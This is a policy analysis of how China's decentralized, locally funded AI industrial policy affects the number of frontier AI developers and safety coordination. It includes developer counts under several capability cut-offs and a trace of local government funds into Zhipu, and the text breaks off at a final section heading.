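# Decentralized industrial policy, the number of frontier AI developers, and safety coordination: how to judge the link

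## What decentralized industrial policy is, and the claim to be judged

Industrial policy means government support for particular companies, industries or activities in pursuit of a national goal. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition from the International Monetary Fund. Industrial policy is decentralized when the central government names the industries it wants, and lower governments design the support, find much of the money and compete with one another for the companies. China supports artificial intelligence largely in this way. Its provinces, cities and urban districts bid for AI companies with cash rewards, cheap computing and investment. In the West, a few developers build the leading models, mostly with private investors' money.

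The contrast matters for AI safety because many proposed precautions work only if rival developers, or rival governments, all follow them. If local subsidies keep producing new developers in China, more parties have to join any such arrangement and more can break it. The argument sounds plausible, but it rests on several separate claims about Chinese politics and about how companies behave in a race.

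### Who decides and who pays

China has 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures (most of them cities), 2,853 counties and some 40,000 townships below its central government, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025). Writers on the subject use "Beijing" to mean the central government, but the city of Beijing is also one of the competing local governments.

The central government mostly sets direction. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it added AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through six areas of the economy and government, with targets of 70 percent integration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, has more than fifty references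 to AI, nearly five times as many as the 2021 plan. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay that traces these plans, treats even the precise targets as signals of priority. When ministries called in January 2026 for a thousand industrial AI agents and five hundred demonstration projects in factories, every province had to take part, but local officials decided the details.

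After 2017, provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered generous subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). Districts offer incentives too. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, gives rewards for model filings, the registrations China requires before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. It raised these rewards from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, according to Zilan Qian's *China's AI Landscape*. Other localities run guidance funds, which invest public money alongside private money, or hand out compute vouchers, which repay part of a company's bill for renting chips.

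China's central government seeded a National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces that want national capital of this kind usually have to commit their own. This division of labour long predates AI policy. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu 2011) reports that in the early 2000s subnational governments accounted for about 70 percent of China's public spending, compared with 46 percent in the United States and 40 percent in Germany, both federations.

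Local governments can also ignore central policies or adopt them slowly. Before 2013, a typical new central policy had reached about ten prefectures three years after its launch. Luo and colleagues find that this number has nearly tripled since, but about nine in ten prefectures are still not reached after three years.

The central government does plan some things directly. In 2022 it began a scheme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, with eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, so that provinces with cheap power would serve the coastal cities where the AI companies are.

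### Why officials compete

Under China's system of "regionally decentralized authoritarianism", as Xu calls it, the Communist Party controls appointments and the appointed officials run most of the economy. Each level of government appoints the leading officials one level down, so mayors don't depend on voters for their jobs. It also signs contracts with these officials that set targets, rewards and penalties. In one Party handbook, work achievement makes up 60 to 70 percent of an official's evaluation. Fieldwork in one county found that the leaders of the three top-ranked townships received a title that improved their chances of promotion, while the county disgraced the bottom 5 percent.

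Governors stay in one province for close to four years on average, so a later governor gets the credit for a project that takes ten years to produce results. A new research park or newly registered model can go into this year's report.

*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) tested the career incentive on the top provincial leaders of 1979 to 1995. The better a province's economy performed, the more likely its leader was to be promoted and the less likely to lose office. Officials also have a revenue incentive to attract companies, because a company that settles in a city widens the city's tax base. In 2005 subnational governments made 74 percent of public spending but collected only 48 percent of the revenue, and tax revenue is one of the "hard targets" in local officials' contracts.

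Other economists emphasize competition itself. A company will hold back from investing if it expects the government to seize the gains later, and it will waste money if it expects a rescue. Qian and Weingast (1997), in *Federalism as a Commitment to Reserving Market Incentives*, argue that decentralized authority and rivalry between jurisdictions help a state credibly commit to neither seize gains nor rescue companies. (Yingyi Qian, the economist, is not the Zilan Qian who studied the filings.) Montinola, Qian and Weingast applied the idea to China in *Federalism, Chinese Style*. Xu objects that China is not a federation in law or in fact, because the central government can take back any power it has delegated and regional leaders answer to their superiors.

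If the federalists are right, local support for AI companies should last as long as it benefits the locality. Xu's account implies that it lasts as long as the central government rewards it, and the central government can change those rewards.

It has done so before. Luo and colleagues traced 115,679 policies from 2004 to 2020 and found that 82 percent began with local governments. Until 2012, an official who scored one standard deviation higher on their index of policy innovation was about 8 percent more likely to be promoted. After 2013 that advantage vanished, and officials who promptly adopted central policies gained a similar one. Local growth still improved an official's chances of promotion, though less than before. The centrally promoted share of an average prefecture's policies rose from about 30 percent to 42 percent.

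Under that study's definition, local support for an industry is top-down once the centre has promoted the industry, so support for AI has been top-down since 2017 at the latest. A further result is that officials avoid copying a policy invented by a direct rival for promotion, because the rival would get the credit, but this reason doesn't apply when the idea comes from the centre. Another is that top-down industrial policies fit a place's existing suppliers and investors less well than home-grown ones do. Together, these results predict that many localities will back AI at the same time, some with little to build on. Xi Jinping made roughly this complaint in July 2025, when he asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing power. The data end in 2020, before the boom in large language models, so the prediction is an inference from other industries.

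### The claim as a chain of four links

Decentralized industrial policy is supposed to affect AI safety through the following steps.

1. Competition among local governments brings more companies into AI than would otherwise enter.
2. More entrants become more frontier developers, meaning companies whose best model is at, or within about six months of, the best publicly available one.
3. More frontier developers make safety coordination harder. Safety coordination means that developers or governments hold to common limits or precautions that each might be tempted to drop alone.
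4. A concentrated industry, in which a handful of firms hold most of the capability, money and computing power, therefore coordinates more easily, and the West has such an industry.

The usual mistake is to prove one link and assume the others. There is plenty of evidence that cities bid for AI companies, but it doesn't show that any frontier developer exists because of the bidding. A city may have paid a company to move fifty kilometres, or paid for a chatbot too minor to matter to frontier developers. The last two links also have gaps. Two companies in a close race can be worse at restraint than six in a loose one, and the Chinese government can give all Chinese developers the same order, however many there are.

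Confidence in a chain of claims can fall quickly as steps are added. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst is 80 percent sure that local competition adds entrants. Assuming each earlier step holds, the analyst is 50 percent sure that the extra entrants yield extra frontier developers, 70 percent sure that extra developers hamper coordination, and 60 percent sure that the West's concentration gives it an advantage. The analyst should then be only about 17 percent sure that all four steps hold (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6).

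The last two links can hold even if the first two fail. If the number of developers matters regardless of who paid for them, the analyst can still assign 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, to the narrower claim that the side with fewer developers coordinates more easily. The remedy would be different, though, because if private money created China's developers, ending local subsidies would not change their number.

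### Who drives Chinese AI

The first two links depend on a dispute about who is in charge, and the people who know the field disagree.

Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues from more than 6,000 records in China's registries, up to November 2025, that private companies drive AI development. They have dominated both the development and deployment of models since 2023. State-owned firms have registered few models (three from China Mobile, five from China Telecom), and state bodies mostly work on infrastructure and narrow applications. Qian also gives local governments a large role, and calls the result a hybrid. Five provinces account for over 80 percent of the models, and she thinks some filings may have been made mainly for the rewards on offer.

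The registry is better evidence of who owns a developer than of who finances it. A private company that files a model in Xuhui and collects the district's reward still appears as private. The registry also lists whole model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and most of the effort at the frontier does not appear in it.

American Affairs describes national orchestration of competition between provinces. It says the central government steers this competition with matching funds, standards and planned infrastructure, and provinces settle into different roles. Hangzhou and Beijing have model developers, while Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with cheap hydroelectric power, has data centres. The best objection to the word "orchestration" comes from the essay itself. The central government did not tell the provinces that found useful specialities to take them up; their resources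 and existing industries made some roles natural and others impossible.

Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that Beijing's policies feed a rivalry it cannot fully control. The Chinese word for it is *neijuan*, or involution, meaning ever fiercer competition over shrinking returns. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. DeepSeek made a 75 percent cut permanent for its V4-Pro model in May 2026. Companies poach each other's researchers, and provinces fund rival champions. Lin cites the American Affairs essay on the provinces' role, so the two accounts draw opposite lessons from some of the same facts. His most telling detail is that Anhui province's AI plan justifies its investments by regional competition, and not by national security or Beijing's directives.

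Most of Lin's examples concern prices and hiring, and a government can lose control of those while keeping firm control of the companies. Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese authorities stopped Ant Group's share offering at the last minute and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. But in April 2023 the internet regulator drafted rules that would have held AI developers to an impossible standard of truth and accuracy, and by July it had softened them after objections from scholars and quiet lobbying by companies including Baidu. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. If they are right, whether Beijing can control its developers depends on the year.

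Some accounts take intermediate positions. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses an official slogan as her summary, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* treats signs of a market bubble, such as the dissolution or deregistration of some 80,000 AI companies in two years, as evidence of industrial policy. DiPippo and colleagues write that the centre deliberately leaves fast-moving fields such as AI to private firms, which it steers with incentives and political oversight. Private ownership is therefore weak evidence for or against the first link. It is more useful to ask what would have happened to the same companies without the local money.

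The answer also matters for coordination. Under the orchestration view, the centre could reduce the number of developers or bind them to a rule whenever it chose, whereas on Lin's account it would struggle to do either.

### What is at stake, and the order of the work

The number of frontier developers affects three kinds of safety arrangement. A safety standard is a common set of precautions for developers, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, and it is harder to maintain when one company can gain by skipping them. Compute controls limit or monitor who can obtain large amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Compute controls may depend less on the number of developers than on the number of chip suppliers and data centres,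 although local governments affect the latter directly when they build data centres to attract industry. An international agreement needs governments that can each bind their own developers and convince one another that they have done so. A crowded industry could make one of these arrangements much harder and barely affect another, so a single verdict on "coordination" would obscure the differences.

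The analyst first counts the frontier developers on each side under several cut-offs, because if a Chinese lead disappears when the cut-off moves, there is little to explain. The next steps are to trace money from local governments to particular developers and to test whether it produced developers that would not otherwise exist. The analyst then forecasts the number of developers, since an agreement that takes years to negotiate will apply to the industry as it is by then. With that forecast, the analyst can work out how extra developers affect each company's incentive to be careful, and apply the result first to a domestic safety standard, next to compute controls and then to an international agreement. The last step is to judge the whole causal chain.

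## Counting the frontier developers in China and the West

China has about 5,100 AI companies, more than 6,000 official records of generative AI services, and either about five frontier developers or none, depending on the definition of "frontier." An analyst can tell whether China has more developers than the West only by using the same measure for both.

### Companies and filings

The 5,100 are companies that called themselves AI firms in 2025. A company can use the label without building a model, so a firm that adds chatbots to other people's websites counts the same as a developer of large language models. ChinaTalk reports that some 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered over two years. That is more than fifteen times as many, so its figure must rest on a far looser definition. A count of companies can help test whether local competition draws firms into AI, but it can't show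 whether any of them reach the frontier. If five of the 5,100 are there, another thousand firms could enter without changing the number of frontier developers.

Each filing concerns an actual product, which makes filings look like better evidence, but regulators use them as a legal check and never meant them to count developers. Qian's records come from two registers. One covers generative AI models that companies offer to the public. The other covers particular functions, such as generating video or a synthetic presenter, so a company like Alibaba can appear many times.

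The register of models also includes organizations that only deploy models. Some filers trained a model from scratch or fine-tuned an open-weight one, which means further training a model whose parameters anyone can download. Others run a Chinese developer's model without changing it. The filers include Tesla, the tutoring company TAL, and a civil engineering college in Shanghai with a model called CivilGPT. Filings for deployments surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which is roughly how long regulators take to review a filing. Most of these filings were for uses of existing models and added no frontier developer.

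Few developers have filed again after updating a model, so the registers also do not show most frontier work. Qian lists ten releases by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in 2025 that together have only three entries. The system does not cover internal models, military research or overseas services.

Like Xuhui, dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay for filings, offering between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each one. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computing for its M1 model. Xuhui's top reward, about $715,000, would cover that bill, but not salaries or failed experiments. Hangzhou offers up to 50 million yuan ($7.1 million) for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens (word fragments). Frontier models train on trillions, so a developer can qualify for Hangzhou's money while still being very far from the frontier.

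The number of filings therefore partly reflects subsidies. Treating it as a count of frontier developers is clearly a mistake when a city's total jumps after it raises its reward but no new local developer enters the capability rankings. An analyst using the data should remove deployments, merge each company's entries, and look up the remaining names in those rankings. The same steps apply to the often-quoted figure of 130 Chinese models for 2023.

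The West keeps no comparable register. Setting 6,000 records against half a dozen Western laboratories amounts to comparing hospital chatbots with Anthropic.

### From a test score to a lag

Capability matches the definition of a frontier developer directly, but the analyst has to convert test scores into months. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine sets of tests into an Intelligence Index. Version 5, launched on October 27, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability.

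*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts a model's score into time by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model matched it. The scores use a companion scale, the Progress Index, which makes models from different dates comparable. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, on September 1. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, on June 9.

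Raschka gives current lags only for those two. The other developers need an estimate, and the two scales allow a rough one.

1. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. A difference of 18 points there matches 31 points on the Progress Index, or about 1.7 each.
2. A model with 42 on the Intelligence Index is 5 points below Kimi, so it would have about 337 − 5 × 1.7, or 328, on the Progress Index.
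3. Public models reached 323 on June 9 and 337 on September 1. They must have reached 328 somewhere from the first date to the second, which puts the lag between 93 and 177 days.
4. By the same conversion, 323 corresponds to about 39 on the Intelligence Index. A developer needs roughly that score to be within six months.

The conversion extrapolates a straight line below the weaker of the two models that define it, so no conclusion should depend on a difference of one or two points.

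Most scores below come from the Artificial Analysis ranking of December 8, as reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). DeepSeek's score dates from October, and Meta's comes from a November post by Artificial Analysis on Muse Ember, Meta's cheaper model.

| Developer | Best model with a known score | Intelligence Index | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
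|---|---|---|---|
| **West** | | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | under 6 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 54 | under 3 months |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 3 to 6 months |
| Amazon | Ergo | about 39 (converted) | 177 days |
| xAI | no score in the ranking | unknown | unknown |
| Mistral | no score in the ranking | unknown | unknown |
| **China** | | | |
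| MiniMax | M4 | 47 | about 3 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 93 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max | 42 to 47 | 3 to 6 months |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 | 42 | 3 to 6 months |
| StepFun | Step 5 | 42 or less | over 3 months |
| Tencent | HY4 | under 36 | about 6 months or more |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | over 6 months |
| ByteDance | no score in the ranking | unknown | unknown |

Google and Meta may stand a little higher than the table shows. Hydrogen is Google's second-tier model, and Meta has a stronger version of Muse Wonder, called Full. In October, Full led all models on one of the nine tests, but it is not in the overall top ten.

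### Recounting at three, six and twelve months

| Cut-off | China | West |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 (2 with a few days' grace) | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 to 6 | 5 to 7 |
| 12 months | 6 to 11 | 5 to 10 |

The lower figure in each range counts developers whose scores place them inside the limit, and the upper figure adds those whose position is unknown or doubtful. With a six-month limit, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are clearly inside in China, and StepFun and ByteDance might be. In the West, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are inside, and xAI and Mistral might be.

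The twelve-month row is the least certain, but DeepSeek belongs in it. DeepSeek's October score tied with that of Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.3, whose lag in cybersecurity Barry measured for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Together, these results suggest that DeepSeek was about eight months behind by December. For the upper bounds, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* charts models from eight Chinese developers and ten Western ones, including Nvidia and two start-ups, Reflection and Thinking Machines. Adding ByteDance and two companies from Huxiu's ranking, Ant and Xiaomi, brings the Chinese side to eleven.

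Near a cut-off, a few days can change the count. Kimi K3.1 Pro was inside a three-month limit until December 1, and Amazon's Ergo reaches a six-month lag on December 9. A developer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better, so an analyst who reports one number for one date is likely to see it change within weeks for no important reason.

### What else moves the capability count

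The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 on the day Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5, because the same models were scored on a harder test. GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on the older version in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, and scored 32 on the new one. MiniMax's M3 went from 44 in June to 19.

Version 5 gives 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45 percent, and 55 percent to complex tasks for AI agents. Chinese models could have lost ground because their developers had tuned them to public tests, or because they are weaker at long tasks. The new scores don't separate the two explanations, although *How far behind are open models?* gives some support to the first. It compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are 8 to 10 months behind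 on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. If the private figure held for every Chinese developer, none would fall within the six-month cut-off.

Older headlines are hard to compare with December's for the same reason. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart in March. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) ranked Moonshot's new Kimi K3 third, based on the Artificial Analysis index. In December, every model in the top ten is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the best Chinese model is twelfth.

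Part of that fall is real. Since October, on version 5 alone, the best American score has risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. But the Chinese lag in time has not clearly grown. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. A three-month lag means a larger gap in points when the leaders are improving quickly. The lag in time is the relevant figure for a definition that uses months, but the points also matter to anyone worried about what a model can do.

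The count also depends on what the tests cover. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on a set of command-line tasks, but barely half as well as the leader on a set of scientific ones. Barry found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, trailed the closed models by 6 to 7 months. If the precaution at issue concerns hacking, the analyst should count developers by their models' cybersecurity results. By that measure, China had perhaps one developer near the cut-off in the autumn.

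Many published lags describe open-weight models, and analysts tend to read them as Chinese lags. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, up from an earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. These figures are a fair guide to the best Chinese developer because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the categories don't match. Amazon's Ergo is open-weight and American, and the Artificial Analysis index lists M4 as proprietary although MiniMax presents it as an open model, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

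The open-weight measure also dates models too late. Raschka dates K3.1 Pro to November 4, when Moonshot released its weights, but Artificial Analysis had published a score for it on October 27. With the earlier date, the lag at launch was at most 56 days.

None of these rankings covers unreleased models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true gap could be smaller or larger than the rankings show, depending on which side holds back more. In *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, a hands-on review of M4, 有机大橘子 (2026) mentions hearing that several other Chinese developers had postponed releases to January. If so, a count made in December may be too low for China.

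Even a public model's score depends on its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, where it would rank well below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The count should use each developer's best setting.

### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply to itself, so they identify frontier developers by training inputs or company size. California, for example, uses thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Either kind of threshold would produce a shorter list of Chinese developers than a count based on model capability, and may also miss some Western models.

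Anthropic said that most of its Claude training in 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations, according to 有机大橘子's review of M4. A threshold that most of the leading developer's training runs stay below is a poor test of who is at the frontier. Chinese developers would stay below it more easily. *Better Models Aren't Enough* (Lucia, 2026) reports an estimate by UBS analyst Xiong Wei that some leading Chinese models cost less than a tenth as much to develop as foreign ones.

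Xiong also puts Chinese prices at around 10 to 20 percent of those of international competitors, which distorts a revenue test. If an American developer sells $2 billion of model access a year, a Chinese rival that sells the same amount of use at 15 percent of the price takes in $300 million and falls below a $500 million threshold. Alibaba and Tencent would pass that threshold on revenue from shopping and games alone, however capable their models were.

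Total computing power gives yet another ranking. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's model team (about 360,000 chips) and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek (fewer than 50,000). With an illustrative cut-off of 500,000 chips, only the two American companies of these four would count as frontier developers. The estimate also puts ByteDance far ahead of DeepSeek, though ByteDance has no score in the capability ranking.

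### How far the two sides differ

Capability data for December 2026 do not show the many Chinese and few Western frontier developers that the claim assumes. The two sides have about the same number with a six-month cutoff, the West has more with a three-month cutoff, and the ranges overlap almost entirely with a twelve-month cutoff. Missing scores for ByteDance, xAI and Mistral could change either total by one or two, which is too little to create a large Chinese lead. The large Chinese counts come from company labels and filings, for which there is no matching Western count.

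The two groups do differ in how their developers' scores are spread. In the West, three companies hold the top ten places, all at least 10 points above Meta's 44. In China, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are within 5 points of one another and often change places. Moonshot led the Chinese group in January. By June Zhipu was ahead with 51, against 44 for both MiniMax and DeepSeek and 43 for Moonshot (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). Moonshot was back in front in July, and in December it shares the lead with MiniMax.

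DeepSeek had a model in the global top ten in January and none in the top twenty by December. MiniMax rose from 19 points to 47 with a single release. Because a developer can leave the list and return within a year, it is safer to count every developer that has been within six months of the frontier at any time in the past twelve months. DeepSeek probably qualifies because of its January ranking, which brings the number of Chinese developers to between five and seven.

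Western AI development is therefore concentrated in a few companies only near the very top. An arrangement among the companies furthest ahead today would need three American companies to sign. Covering models three to six months behind them would also require Meta, Amazon and at least four Chinese companies of nearly equal strength.

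## Tracing local government money into an AI developer

Zhipu is one of the four Chinese developers clearly within six months of the frontier. A team from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 under its corporate name, Knowledge Atlas. The detailed investor record it had to publish for the listing shows that funds owned by local governments supplied nearly half of the money it raised before listing.

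An analyst should start with the developer, list every payment into it, find out who owns each investor, and look up the terms of each payment. National totals are easier to find, but most of the money in them never reaches a model developer, and some is counted more than once.

### How a guidance fund works

Guidance funds usually support companies by buying their shares. They spread after 2014, when a revised budget law let higher authorities take back money that a local government had left idle for more than two years. Officials needed somewhere to put unspent subsidies, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a survey of Chinese state investors.

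The national venture capital fund of 2025 has the usual layers, which ChinaTalk describes:

1. The central government's planning commission and finance ministry set up a national fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion).
2. The national fund seeds three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. Each has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan.
3. The regional funds invest in smaller sub-funds, typically run by private venture capital firms, which are supposed to know the industry and bring in other investors.
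4. A sub-fund buys shares in a company.

The scheme is meant to draw in a trillion yuan of regional and private money over its lifetime, ten times the central contribution. Each fund has limited partners, who supply the money, and a general partner, the firm that manages it. Chinese governments are unusually active limited partners. Some demand a say in every decision, and some veto or choose the companies a fund invests in.

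Cities and districts run similar chains and also invest directly. Liang Sumin of Inno Investment Bank told KrASIA that 20 to 30 percent of state capital used to go directly to start-ups, and that the share is rising. Haidian, the Beijing district that contains Tsinghua, set up an investment company in 2019 with 6 billion yuan. The company backs private managers' funds and also buys shares in companies, including Zhipu.

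### How patient money becomes impatient

Guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, which should suit a company that needs years of research before it makes a profit. But the investors who deal with the company often want results within three to five years.

Companies that take state investment tend to put money into visible local projects at the expense of longer-term research. One reason is that local officials change posts every three to five years. The investment also comes with targets for jobs, tax revenue and local output. It often carries a reinvestment duty (*fantou*), which requires the company to bring capital back to the place that funded it, for example by opening a subsidiary there.

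Private managers also set deadlines. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Under guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, investors have only six months to use this right after the company misses the target, so an investor who waits longer risks losing it.

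Suppose a city fund invests 500 million yuan in 2025, on terms that require the company to list within four years and set simple interest at 8 percent a year. If the company misses the date, it owes 500 × (1 + 4 × 0.08), or 660 million yuan, which is more than twice Zhipu's 2024 revenue of 312 million. The national fund at the top of the chain could wait until 2040 or later, but the company has to plan for 2029 because missing the earliest deadline in the chain can ruin it.

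In January 2025 the central government issued guidelines that call for longer review periods, more tolerance of failed investments, and an end to funds that exist only to lure companies to a place. There is little evidence on whether local officials have changed their behaviour. Verdict reported that when Hangzhou's funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, the company promised to emphasize support for businesses in the surrounding province and the Yangtze River Delta.

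### Targets, commitments and cash

By the end of 2024, China's 2,178 guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital, according to the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO. Committed capital is the amount investors have promised to a fund. Paid-in capital is the amount they have transferred, often in instalments as the manager finds companies to invest in. Zero2IPO's total adds up the funds' registered capital, which owners can pay in over time, so it doesn't show how much cash the funds hold or have invested.

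It also includes funds for public-private infrastructure projects. Without those, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan against a target of 10.39 trillion. Quoting the target therefore overstates even the promised money by about 60 percent.

ChinaTalk also reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, a category that covers far more than model developers, including chips. A quarter of the 7.7 trillion yuan promised would be about 1.9 trillion, nearly 500 times what local governments' funds put into Zhipu, but this calculation applies a share of the money from one period to promises from another.

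The 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in 2025, is meant for early-stage companies, from chips and data to robots and self-driving cars, so only some of it could reach a model developer. Part of its money comes from the 344 billion yuan third phase of China's semiconductor fund, so adding the two totals counts that part twice.

The 100 billion yuan venture fund can be double-counted in the same way. Its three regional funds together have more than 100 billion yuan in registered capital, part of which must come from the national fund. Adding the two levels would count that part twice and give a total above 200 billion yuan, even if no company had received any money.

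### Vouchers, grants and free offices

Cities also support AI companies without taking shares in them. They hand out compute vouchers, pay research grants, reward companies that file a model or release an open-weight one, and lend start-ups free premises. The amounts are small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

A voucher usually has a rate, which is the share of the computing bill the city repays, and a cap. Some cities offer a higher rate for Chinese chips. Suppose the rate is 80 percent and the cap is 8 million yuan a year:

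| Computing bill (million yuan) | Voucher pays (million yuan) | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (about what MiniMax reported for its M1 model) | 3.0 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |

The voucher covers most of a small developer's computing bill and less than 1 percent of a large one's. Once the bill passes 10 million yuan, the company pays full price for every additional hour of computing, so the voucher gives a large developer no reason to train a bigger model.

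Large developers could collect vouchers in several cities. Zhipu has subsidiaries in at least eight mainland cities besides Beijing. If it received the full 8 million yuan in ten places, the total would still be under 4 percent of the 2,195 million yuan it spent on research and development in 2024.

Grants add little money. Hangzhou's top award of 50 million yuan for a foundation model equals about 2 percent of the same year's research spending. Companies usually record government grants as "other income", and Knowledge Atlas reported only 19 million yuan under that heading for 2024, from all sources, in the accounts it filed in Hong Kong. The true figure could be higher, because accounting rules also let a company subtract a grant from the cost it covers.

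Free office space is worth less than it sounds. Zhipu had 657 research staff in mid-2025. Assuming 10 square metres each and a rent of 5 yuan per square metre a day, their office space would cost about 12 million yuan a year.

Vouchers, grants and offices can therefore help explain why so many companies enter the industry, but not how a company pays for frontier research. To trace that funding, an analyst has to look at shares in the company.

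Since August 2024, a Chinese regulation on fair competition has barred subsidies and tax preferences for particular businesses unless a law authorizes them. A city that wants to back one company therefore takes less legal risk by buying its shares at the price other investors pay.

### Who financed Zhipu

Zhipu raised 8,364 million yuan in eight rounds before it listed. The early money came mostly from venture capital firms and technology companies, including 600 million yuan from Ant Group's investment vehicles, 300 million from Meituan and 200 million from Tencent. The funds below began investing in November 2024, after Zhipu had released several generations of models.

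| Local government behind the fund | When Zhipu completed the round | Paid (million yuan) | Stake before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin (Wuqing district) | December 2024 | 950 | 3.90% |
| Beijing (Haidian district) | December 2024 | 500 | 2.05% |
| Beijing (city AI fund) | November 2024 and May 2025 | 400 | 1.98% |
| Beijing (Daxing district) | December 2024 | 300 | 1.23% |
| Zhuhai | May 2025 | 500 | 2.05% |
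| Shanghai (Pudong district) | May 2025 | 500 | 2.05% |
| Hangzhou (city and Shangcheng district) | May 2025 | 450 | 1.85% |
| Chengdu (high-tech zone) | May 2025 | 300 | 1.23% |
| **Total** | | **3,900** | **16.3%** |

In Zhipu's 2025 fundraising, funds from five cities paid 1,950 million of 2,455 million yuan (79 percent), which was 23 percent of everything the company raised before listing. Including the late-2024 investments, local government funds supplied 3,900 million yuan (roughly $550 million), or 47 percent of the pre-listing total. They got only 16 percent of the shares because they bought late, paying about 60 yuan a share in the last round, while investors in early 2023 paid 14 yuan.

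The cities paid the same price per share as the private investors alongside them, but some of their money did not buy shares at first. Zhuhai's 500 million yuan, for example, went in as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Investors also received redemption rights, protection against later share sales at lower prices, and rights to nominate directors.

The redemption rights added 469 million yuan to Zhipu's 2024 loss on paper, about 16 percent of the total, because the company had to treat the possible buybacks as a debt that grew over time. Investors gave up the rights just before Zhipu first applied to list, in June 2025, but the rights would have returned if it had not listed within twelve months. Zhipu listed almost six months before that deadline.

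There are also signs of reinvestment duties. Zhipu set up a Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024 with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount the Tianjin fund paid two months later. A Beijing subsidiary set up in September 2024 has registered capital of 300 million yuan, which matches Daxing's payment. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Zhuhai, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Chengdu. Companies open offices for many reasons, and matching sums don't prove a contract, but a reinvestment duty would produce this pattern.

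### What the money paid for

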